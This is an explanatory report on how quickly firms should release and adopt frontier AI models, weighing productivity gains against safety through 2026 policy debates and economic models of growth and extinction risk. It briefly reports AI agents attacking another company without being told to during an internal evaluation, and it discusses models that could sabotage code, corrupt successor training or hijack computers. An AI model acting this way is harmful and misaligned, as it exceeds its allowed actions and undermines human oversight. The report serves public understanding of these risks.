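# How Fast Large Firms Should Deploy Frontier AI: Effects on Productivity and Safety

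## What speed of deployment means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few developers, of which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the best known, train these models and decide when others may use them. Banks, hospitals, law firms and software companies then use the models in their own work or build them into products. Some people argue that established firms should release and adopt the most capable models quickly and with few restrictions, because every delay means lost economic and social gains. Many safety researchers favour slower or staged release, to allow time for testing and for safeguards and society's defences to develop.

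Large firms can be developers, which decide when a model becomes available, or adopters, which decide when to use an available model. The payments company Stripe, an adopter, had early access to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. Stripe reported that the model made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Developers are also adopters because they use their own models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies.

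A developer that delays releasing a model keeps it from everyone outside the company, including criminals. Once the model is on sale, a firm can avoid its own mistakes with it by waiting to adopt it, but the firm also gives up its own gains, and attackers can still buy access.

### From training to use

A developer trains a model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on huge collections of text and practice tasks. Postponing a training run is the developer's first chance to slow down.

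Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model, including for AI research, before or without releasing it. It often begins while the model is still being developed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects examples. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development, and the company reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding system, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. A developer therefore gets some of a new model's benefits, and faces some of its risks, before anyone else can use it. A model that pursues the wrong goals, or that an intruder has tampered with, could plant weaknesses in the company's code or corrupt the data that will train its successor. The developer can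 slow this stage by limiting which employees may use the model and for what.

Testing overlaps with internal use. Staff and outside evaluators check whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, for example, and whether its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour. A common one is a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones.

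The US government may also test a model. President Donald Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order does not give the government power to require a licence. The White House finalised the scheme in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warned clients of the law firm Fenwick that the review could delay new capabilities for companies that rely on frontier models but don't build them.

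After testing, the developer may choose a staged release, giving the model to a small or vetted group first and then widening access in steps. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Governments can also press for a staged release. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). General release follows when any paying or registered user can use the model.

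Frontier AI changes little in the economy until firms use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review on the legal site Jotwell, building the next language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion. Narayanan compares the last step with the electrification of factories, which required changes to organisations as well as new machines. A firm can slow diffusion deliberately by running a pilot first or requiring a person to check the output. It can also slow diffusion unintentionally, because retraining staff and rebuilding procedures take time.

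### Four meanings of speed

Several kinds of delay can operate at once, and they are easy to confuse. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) announced several slowdowns at Anthropic. The company had paused the general release of new models until its misuse classifiers improved, and had limited its employees' use of one model while testing continued. It would also try out a two-week wait before using frontier models to train later ones. There was also a six-week delay, which news reports described differently. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a delay to the model's release, while Barbara Ortutay's Associated Press report, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), described a delay to its training. A release delay withholds a finished model from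 the public while the developer may go on using it, whereas a training delay leaves no finished model for anyone to use.

| Meaning of "speed" | Who controls it | Ways to slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of development: how quickly the best models improve | Developers | Postpone training; limit computing power for research |
| Date of release: when outsiders get a given model | Developers, sometimes under government pressure | Test for longer; release in stages |
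| Restrictions: what users may do with the model once they have it | Developers | Block some topics; vet users; keep the weights private |
| Pace of adoption: how quickly firms put the model to use | Adopting firms | Run pilots; require human review |

An argument about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow the rate at which models improve. A developer that slowed its releases but not its development would instead widen the gap between the models it uses itself and the models everyone else has.

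Releasing a model sooner can mean releasing it with more restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names on the same day. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, and redirect them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted cyberdefenders with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic acknowledged that the public version's safeguards were broader than they should be, and said this was because it wanted to release the model soon. Making the safeguards narrow and accurate first would have delayed the release, so someone who wants both quick release and few restrictions may have to choose between them.

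### Degrees of release

Release is also a matter of degree. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged the options in six levels. At the closed end, only the developer can use the model, and outsiders may not know it exists. Hosted access lets people use the model through a website or app. Access through an application programming interface (API) lets other companies' software send requests to the model, so they can build products on it while the weights stay on the provider's servers. A downloadable model gives users the weights. A fully open release adds everything else, including the training data. The sixth level, gradual or staged release, fits a little awkwardly among the others because it describes moving from one level of access to another.

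As access widens, outsiders can audit and study a model more easily, and the developer finds it harder to control misuse. Solaiman also considers the concentration of power a drawback of closed models, since a few wealthy companies decide who benefits.

Hosted and API access allow what *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes as a controlled interaction between user and model. Users can use the model but don't get the information needed to rebuild it. Shevlane distinguishes two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer worried about amateur medical diagnosis could turn away users who want the model for that purpose, without having to remove medicine from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to get around the use controls.

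Structured access makes a release partly reversible. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in a hosted model can withdraw the capability or suspend the user, though it cannot undo harm that has already happened. It cannot recall weights that people have copied. Releasing a model early is therefore less risky through an API than as a download, and an argument for releasing quickly in one form may not apply to the other.

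### Safety frameworks

Many developers have written down in advance what would make them hold a model back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a frontier AI safety framework as a set of guidelines for anticipating and managing risks from frontier models, including how test results connect to decisions about development and deployment. These frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds. A developer names an ability that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and then tests the model for it. If the model has that ability, the developer must put the required safeguards in place before going further.

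By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety frameworks, according to the evaluation organisation METR in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards against misuse before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

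A California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish a framework and to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Other rules are more open to interpretation, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release in most of the legal texts it examined.

With a framework of this kind, a developer can decide whether to deploy a model, but Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that the framework does not cover when to release it. A model can clear every threshold and still be useful to attackers, and the developer must then decide who gets it first and how long the others wait.

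### Weighing a delay

For decisions about timing, the basic comparison is simple. A delay is worth making when the expected harm it averts exceeds the cost of delay. That cost is the benefit users lose because they have the previous model, and not the new one, while they wait:

cost of delay = (value of new model − value of old model) × number of users × length of delay

In an invented example, a developer has 2 million users, and its new model would be worth $5 a week more to each of them than the current one. A six-week delay would therefore cost 2 million × $5 × 6, or $60 million. Immediate release carries a 2% chance of a misuse disaster costing $10 billion. If six weeks of work on the classifiers would cut that chance to 1%, the delay would avert an expected $100 million of harm, so the developer should wait. If the work would cut the chance only to 1.5%, the delay would avert an expected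 $50 million, and the developer should release immediately.

This calculation leaves out the total value of AI because users keep the old model while they wait. Suppose the current model is worth $50 a week to each user and the new one is worth $55. A delay then loses each user $5 a week. Someone who counted the full $55 would put the cost of the delay at $660 million and reject it in both cases. The opposite error is to credit a delay with preventing every harm that AI might do, when it prevents only the part that the extra time removes.

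In the example, changing the probability of a rare disaster by half a percentage point reverses the answer, and nobody can measure that probability so precisely.

An estimate of a delay's effects should count the users who would have switched to the new model during the delay, plus any whose later adoption it pushes back. It should also include benefits to other people, such as the customers of a hospital's software supplier or the hospital's patients. A six-week delay averts a disaster only if someone uses the time to fix something; otherwise the disaster happens six weeks later. A delay also does not stop people who can get a similar model elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes this point about well-funded attackers, who may steal weights or turn to a comparable foreign model while defenders with fewer resources go without.

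The same comparison works for restrictions. When a classifier in Fable 5 hands a request to Opus 4.8, the user loses the difference in quality between the two models' answers. According to Anthropic, this happens in under 5% of sessions, so the average user loses little, but a biologist may lose most of the new model's benefit because at launch Fable 5 handed over most requests about biology and chemistry.

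### The disputed claim and the evidence

The claim in dispute is that once a large developer has a frontier model ready, delaying it by further weeks or months, or restricting it further, would usually do more harm than it prevents, and that large adopting firms likewise lose more than they gain by waiting. Someone who thinks AI is enormously valuable can still reject this claim if they believe the next model adds little to the last. Delay might also do nothing to reduce the danger, in which case even someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could accept the claim.

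Evidence of several kinds could help estimate what is lost by delaying deployment. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets AI help, can measure what a model is worth to a worker. But a trial that compares AI with no AI overstates the loss from delay, because the relevant comparison is with the previous model. Natural experiments, in which outside events change access for some people and not others, can show what people lose when access stops or comes late. Adoption surveys and productivity statistics help estimate how many people use AI and how soon a release affects output.

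Evidence on averted harm can come from records of staged releases, which can show what developers and defenders did with the time they had. Incident records can show which harms occurred and whether they came before or after release. Medicines and self-driving cars provide cases from industries that have been weighing caution against delay for longer. Economic models combine the two sides of the comparison. For an unprecedented catastrophe, there is little to rely on besides these models, and their results then depend heavily on the probabilities the modeller assumes.

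## The arguments for fast release and for slow release

In 2026, many people asking for a slowdown worked at the companies that build frontier models. Most wanted to slow the development of new models, and they said less about when to release finished ones to outsiders. Their opponents objected mainly to government testing and to rules that China would not follow. The two groups agree on a good deal. For example, Amodei, who wants to slow down, expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

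### Positions in 2026

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures at one count. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the number soon rose to 1,224 and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

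The signatories reasoned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the resulting systems. Society may then need to slow development to gain time. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately or to hold back finished models, so a person could sign the letter and still favour quick release. Some signatories wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in a personal comment, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

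Amodei made a fuller case in two essays. In September he argued for slowing because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July without being told to. In November he argued that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models and on how governments regulate them. He rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wanted developers to slow down enough to make careful choices.

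The November essay proposed five principles for US legislation, summarised in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block any release or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The other two principles would slow development directly.

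One of these is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The rule does not appear to stop the developer from selling the model in the meantime. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a longer slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that such a rule, starting in January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

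The other principle would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry. One way is to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds, unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research and development. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), pacing reduces the share of a company's computing power used for research on new capabilities from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Under such a cap, a company might serve more customers with its existing models but release its next ones later.

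Lifland considers a slowdown of months far too short. He thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, which is longer than the US lead over China. He therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research and development and seek an international deal, then resume slowly if the negotiations fail.

The investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", opposes this approach. In August he called a proposed regulatory agency "a DMV for AI", after the Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses drivers in many US states. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the rules would handicap the US against China, which would not adopt them. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety and labour rules, and that some of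 China's AI laws are already stricter than American ones. Kahn's examples show that a regulated industry can stay competitive, but not how long a model would wait for approval.

### Arguments for speed

People who favour quick release usually argue first that users lose benefits while they wait. Amodei also takes this argument seriously, because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

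1. *Frontier models can save lives, raise incomes and speed up science.* Amodei has conceded that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", as Kahn reported.
2. *The newest model does these things much better than the model people already have.* For many users the gap between one model and the next may be small. A new medicine also needs years of trials, so a six-week wait for a model need not delay the medicine by six weeks, and the developer can give medical researchers early access.
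3. *Benefits lost during a delay never come back.* This is true of a patient who dies waiting. A company that rewrites its software in March instead of February loses only a month's use of the new version.

OpenAI has long argued that developers learn by releasing models in steps, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, set out the reasoning in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023).

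1. *Laboratory tests cannot reveal every way in which people will use or misuse a model.* Few people on either side dispute this.
2. *If developers release weaker models first, problems appear while they are still small enough to fix.* This premise becomes less secure as models improve. Altman wrote in 2023 that OpenAI would change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted. By 2026 frontier agents could find and exploit weaknesses in real software, as Dawn Song of Meta pointed out in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*.
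3. *Developers need general release to learn these things.* A few thousand vetted users can reveal the common failures. But they are unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in a million conversations, or the tricks of criminals whom the vetting keeps out.

Altman's essay also argued that a gradual transition to very capable AI would be safer than a sudden one. The same argument can be applied to how AI is released.

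1. *A developer keeps improving its models while it holds them back from the public.* This need not happen if the developer slows its research as well, and that is what the waiting period and the cap on computing power are for.
2. *When the hold ends, the public receives several rounds of improvement at once.* The developer could still release the intermediate models one by one, although that would lengthen the delay.
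3. *People and institutions cope better with several small changes than with one large one.* Small changes that arrive every few weeks may also be too much for them.

Stopping development altogether could also produce a jump in capabilities. If chip factories kept running while nobody trained new models, developers would have far more computing power when they resumed. Altman gave this as a reason to prefer developing advanced AI sooner. The concern applies more to a long pause than to a moderate slowdown, during which developers would still use much of the new computing power.

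A fourth argument for fast release concerns defence. Amodei says AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI.

1. *Frontier models help defenders to find and repair weaknesses.*
2. *Attackers will soon have similar models, whatever one developer does.* A short delay can still help if defenders receive the model during it and attackers do not.
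3. *Defenders need general release to benefit fully.* A developer can instead give the model first to the people who maintain widely used software, whose repairs protect everyone who installs them. General release gives attackers the model on the same day, before anyone has installed a repair. The drawback of going to the maintainers first is that a small hospital with its own custom software gets no help until later.

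Sacks's point about China belongs to a wider argument about rivals, which companies use about one another and governments use about other countries.

1. *If one developer or country slows down, the others will carry on.* The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never agree to one. Yet Musk and Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, as Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted. Neither a prediction nor a friendly reply shows what a company would do when a delay became expensive.
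2. *The country or company that falls behind will find it hard to catch up, and the new leader may use its position badly.*
3. *Delaying a release gives up the lead.* A developer that withholds a finished model still has the model. By releasing it, the developer lets rivals copy some of its abilities by training on its answers, a method called distillation. What the developer does lose is revenue and customers, and those help to pay for its next model.

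According to Stanton, Amodei proposes countering competition from China by combining domestic regulation with limits on chip exports, better protection of model weights and a crackdown on distillation. If these measures slowed China as much as regulation slowed the United States, the American lead would survive. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quoted Amodei as saying that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If one company waited alone, a US competitor could therefore overtake it long before a Chinese one did.

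Sacks raised a further objection, that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". It applies with most force to a staged release.

1. *In a staged release, a company or a government chooses who gets the model first.*
2. *Those users gain an advantage over everyone else.* In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5. The British government then began to assess how losing access to frontier models would affect the country. Kahn cited concerns there that even brief delays could hurt productivity and leave companies more exposed to cyberattacks.
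3. *General release spreads that power widely.* Amodei replied that even openly available models solve only part of the problem, because people still need computing power to run them. A developer can also limit favouritism by publishing its criteria for early access and setting a date for general release.

### Arguments for delay

Supporters of delay often argue that an early release might cause harms that nobody can reverse, whereas a developer that waits too long can still release its model later.

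1. *A frontier model could cause irreversible harm.* Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents could take over the internet by hijacking its computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. The world could recover from that. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* concentrates on existential risks, from which it could not.
2. *Waiting keeps every option open.* A patient who dies during the wait has no options left, so delay can do irreversible harm too.
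3. *Holding back the release makes the catastrophe less likely.* It would do little about a catastrophe that began inside the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and no release date would have prevented that.

Many people who test frontier models fear that their methods are falling behind. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expects new models that significantly increase the consequences of misuse and misalignment to arrive every couple of weeks, according to a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*.

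1. *Capabilities improve faster than tests and safeguards do.* Carroll worries that efforts to reduce the risks may not keep up.
2. *A developer therefore cannot be confident that a new model is safe when it is ready for sale.*
3. *More time before release would close the gap.* This is where iterative deployment supplies a strong reply, because some faults appear only when many people use a model. More testing may also fail to settle the matter. Lifland supports government power to block models but expects disputed judgements, because the science of assessing their risks is still immature.

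Even if every model passed its tests, society might still struggle to adapt. Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it was unclear whether social and political systems were mature enough for the power that AI would bring.

1. *Governments, firms and professions change more slowly than AI does.* In a later essay Amodei compared political institutions with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.
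2. *People come to harm when AI changes their work or exposes them to new dangers before the rules catch up.*
3. *Delay lets institutions catch up.* Institutions adapt mostly to things they can see. A court or a school cannot prepare for a model that it knows nothing about, so a secret delay gives it no help. Legislators may also waste the time. US legislation on AI had largely stalled by November 2026, according to Stanton.

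Economists would recognise the next argument as one about externalities, costs that fall on people other than those who cause them.

1. *A developer earns the revenue from an early release, while other people bear most of the cost of a disaster.* A company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $5 trillion of damage.
2. *Competition penalises any developer that waits alone.* Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation with the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which each player does better by defecting although all would do better by cooperating.
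3. *Developers therefore release their models too early.* This does not follow from the first two premises alone, because developers also fail to capture all the benefits. If a model helps a hospital to save a patient, the patient gains far more than the hospital pays for the model. Developers will release too late if the benefits they cannot charge for are larger than the harms they do not pay for.

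Courts can make developers pay for more of the harm. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but he also wants regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability alone is not enough. Karpf also points to existing powers, citing Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission, which she once led, could enforce the law against AI companies much more aggressively.

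The last argument for delay concerns what researchers could do with the time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, lists three things that make advanced AI safer to develop. They are progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development when safety requires it. Restraint matters most when safety progress and risk evaluation are falling behind.

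1. *Researchers can make models much safer if they have more time.* Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that many years are necessary, in which case a delay of a few weeks would achieve little.
2. *Today's models are good enough to learn from.* Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like learning about human psychology from bacteria. A critic could use the same reasoning to put off the slowdown again, since next year's models will resemble the dangerous ones even more closely.
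3. *Developers will spend the time on safety.* They might spend it on making the next model more capable instead. A delay to release does not prevent this, which is why Amodei and Lifland concentrate on development.

*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues that slowing down could bring the benefits sooner. If a serious accident would lead governments to ban new models for five years, a six-month delay that prevented the accident would save time overall.

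### The charge of self-interest

Various critics suspect that the companies calling for a slowdown stand to gain from it. IGP's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company was then preparing to go public. Sacks accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic would use fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China called the companies' proposals a "Cold War tactic".

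Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that each of his September proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was already ahead of its competitors. Karpf is especially sceptical of evaluators who work inside the companies. If the industry pays them well, they depend on the people they are supposed to check. If they earn much less than the employees beside them, they will eventually apply for jobs at those companies. Karpf compares them with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Bank supervisors are different because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines.

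Amodei has replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that burden large developers and exempt smaller ones. In his November essay, he also partly met Karpf's objection by calling for compulsory rules and, as Stanton reported, warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Anthropic's self-interest is a good reason not to let it write the rules or check its own compliance. But that self-interest is not evidence about whether safety tests lag behind capabilities, and anyone who profits from selling models quickly could be suspected of self-interest too.

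### What the public and researchers prefer

Most US adults think AI is developing too fast, according to a poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published in October 2026 (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In the poll, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

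The question about pace was about AI development in general and did not mention any cost of slowing down. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked more than 3,000 US adults about the trade-off between rules and speed. Of these, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted development to go as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Neither survey included a question about when developers should release a finished model.

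AI researchers were more divided when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% of respondents chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. The survey is now three years old and predates the rapid automation of AI research that worried the letter's signatories. The letter doesn't show how researchers' views have changed since then, because people chose whether to sign and nobody counted those who disagreed.

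### Premises that evidence can test

Research cannot determine how much extra income would justify a greater concentration of power. Many of the other premises are claims about how people and companies behave, which researchers can test.

| Premise | Used to argue for | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The newest model is much more useful than the previous one | Speed | Randomised trials that compare successive models |
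| People lose a lot when access stops or comes late | Speed | Natural experiments such as bans and outages |
| Firms adopt new models so quickly that a few weeks matter | Speed | Adoption surveys and productivity statistics |
| Wide use reveals faults that tests missed | Speed | Incident records, compared with the developer's earlier tests |
| Rivals soon match a model that one developer withholds | Speed | Release dates of comparable models |
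| Defenders make good use of a head start | Staged release | Records of what they repaired before general release |
| Serious harms mostly come after release | Delay of release | Incident records that separate internal use from public use |
| Developers and governments use extra time to reduce risk | Delay | Records of past delays, including those in other industries |

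## Economic models of the best pace

Economists have studied the choice between speed and caution by imagining a single "planner" who controls a risky technology and wants the best outcome for society. These models can help to work out how fast a society would want to go if it had the choice. Unlike the firms in racing models, the planner has no rivals who could release the technology first, so the models can't predict what companies will do.

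### Growth against a yearly chance of extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to a rate g but carries a chance δ of human extinction for every year of use. The planner chooses T, the number of years to run it. If humanity survives, each person's yearly consumption rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT) and stays there. The planner maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the utility, or wellbeing, that survivors get from their consumption:

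expected utility = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) × a constant

One more year of AI makes survivors richer by g, and it exposes everyone to a further chance δ of losing everything. To put the two on one scale, Jones uses v, the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000, so v is about 6. The planner should run the AI until v has risen to

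v = g/δ

The value of life rises with income because richer people have more to lose and gain less from each extra dollar. How quickly it rises depends on the curvature of utility, measured by γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and in Jones's calibration an average American already has six-sevenths of the wellbeing that infinite wealth would bring.

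If AI raises growth (g) to 10% a year and the extinction risk (δ) is 1% a year, then g/δ is 10, and the planner runs the AI until v rises from 6 to 10.

- With γ = 1, v equals 6 + ln(c/c₀). The logarithm must reach 4, so consumption must rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The total chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.
- With γ = 2, v equals 7(c/c₀) − 1. Consumption needs to rise by only 57%, which takes four and a half years, and the total chance of extinction is 4%.

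If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. The value of life already exceeds 5, so the planner never turns the AI on, whichever value of γ is right.

Under the same rule, releasing an AI model that permanently raised consumption by 0.1% would be worth an extinction risk of at most 0.1%/6, or about 1 in 6,000. This compares releasing the model with never releasing it. The growth model doesn't address timing, because all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and T measures how much AI to use rather than when to start.

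In a second model, Jones lets AI lengthen life. Adopting AI carries a one-off extinction risk and raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. It may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest extinction risk the planner would accept.

| Curvature of utility (γ) | Death rate stays at 1% a year | Death rate falls to 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
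| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The ceiling on wellbeing limits the benefit of greater wealth but not that of longer life, because ordinary deaths and extinction both take away years of life. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption, starting immediately, would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Extra income therefore cannot justify a large risk unless AI also saves lives.

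A planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less risk if AI only makes people richer, because extinction would destroy more. If AI also lengthens life, the same planner accepts far more risk, since all future generations would live longer too. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. Jones points out that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk.

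Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that the result depends on whether wellbeing has a ceiling. If the extinction risk could not fall to zero, the planner in their model would often prefer never to develop AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable tasks. The planner would reverse this preference only if wellbeing could grow without limit.

The planner in the second model chooses between AI now and no AI ever. Refusing AI means giving up a century of extra life, far more than people would lose from a short delay, so these results don't settle whether to wait six weeks.

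### Paying to reduce the risk

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, takes the arrival of AI as certain and asks how much money to put into making it safer. If s is the share of national income that goes to safety, the best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × extinction risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years' consumption for the value of an average American's remaining life, the right-hand side comes to 1.8%. The full calculation gives a much higher best share, 15.8% of income every year, if the 1% risk arrives in ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it. For comparison, the United States gave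 up about 4% of its income during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different guesses. The average best share was 8.1%, even though the calculation ignored future generations. But in a third of the simulations the best share was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

The value of remaining life can also be used to calculate how much a delay must lower the extinction risk to be worthwhile. As an invented example, suppose a new model would raise everyone's consumption by 0.1%. A six-week delay then costs each person 0.1% × 6/52, or about 0.00012 of a year's consumption. Dividing by 180, the value of remaining life in years of consumption, gives less than one in a million, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by at least that much. Now suppose the model would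 also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.99% as soon as people had it. The delay would then lead to about 12 more deaths per million people. It would have to lower the extinction risk by about 12 in a million, about nineteen times as much as before, so a small effect on health can outweigh the whole effect on income.

An extension of Jones's growth model lets the planner pause for safety work before turning the AI on. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists the extension among earlier studies of timing. The extension's economy also grows at 2% a year without AI, which makes AI less urgent, so a planner with γ at 1.01 would run the AI for 15 years instead of 37. In one test, AI brought 30% growth and a six-month pause cut the yearly extinction risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised welfare only when utility had little curvature and the planner either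 discounted the future lightly or got the larger cut in risk.

The extension also calculates the best length of pause. Its original table put this at zero for planners with more sharply curved utility, which was surprising because those planners gain least from fast growth. A correction added in August 2025 explains that the computer code had stopped at a choice that was better than its neighbours but not the best overall. New code found that pauses longer than zero could be best, so the original table is not good evidence against pausing.

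### Learning by waiting and learning by using

The models so far assume that the planner knows the risk. If the planner can learn more about it, waiting has an option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives.

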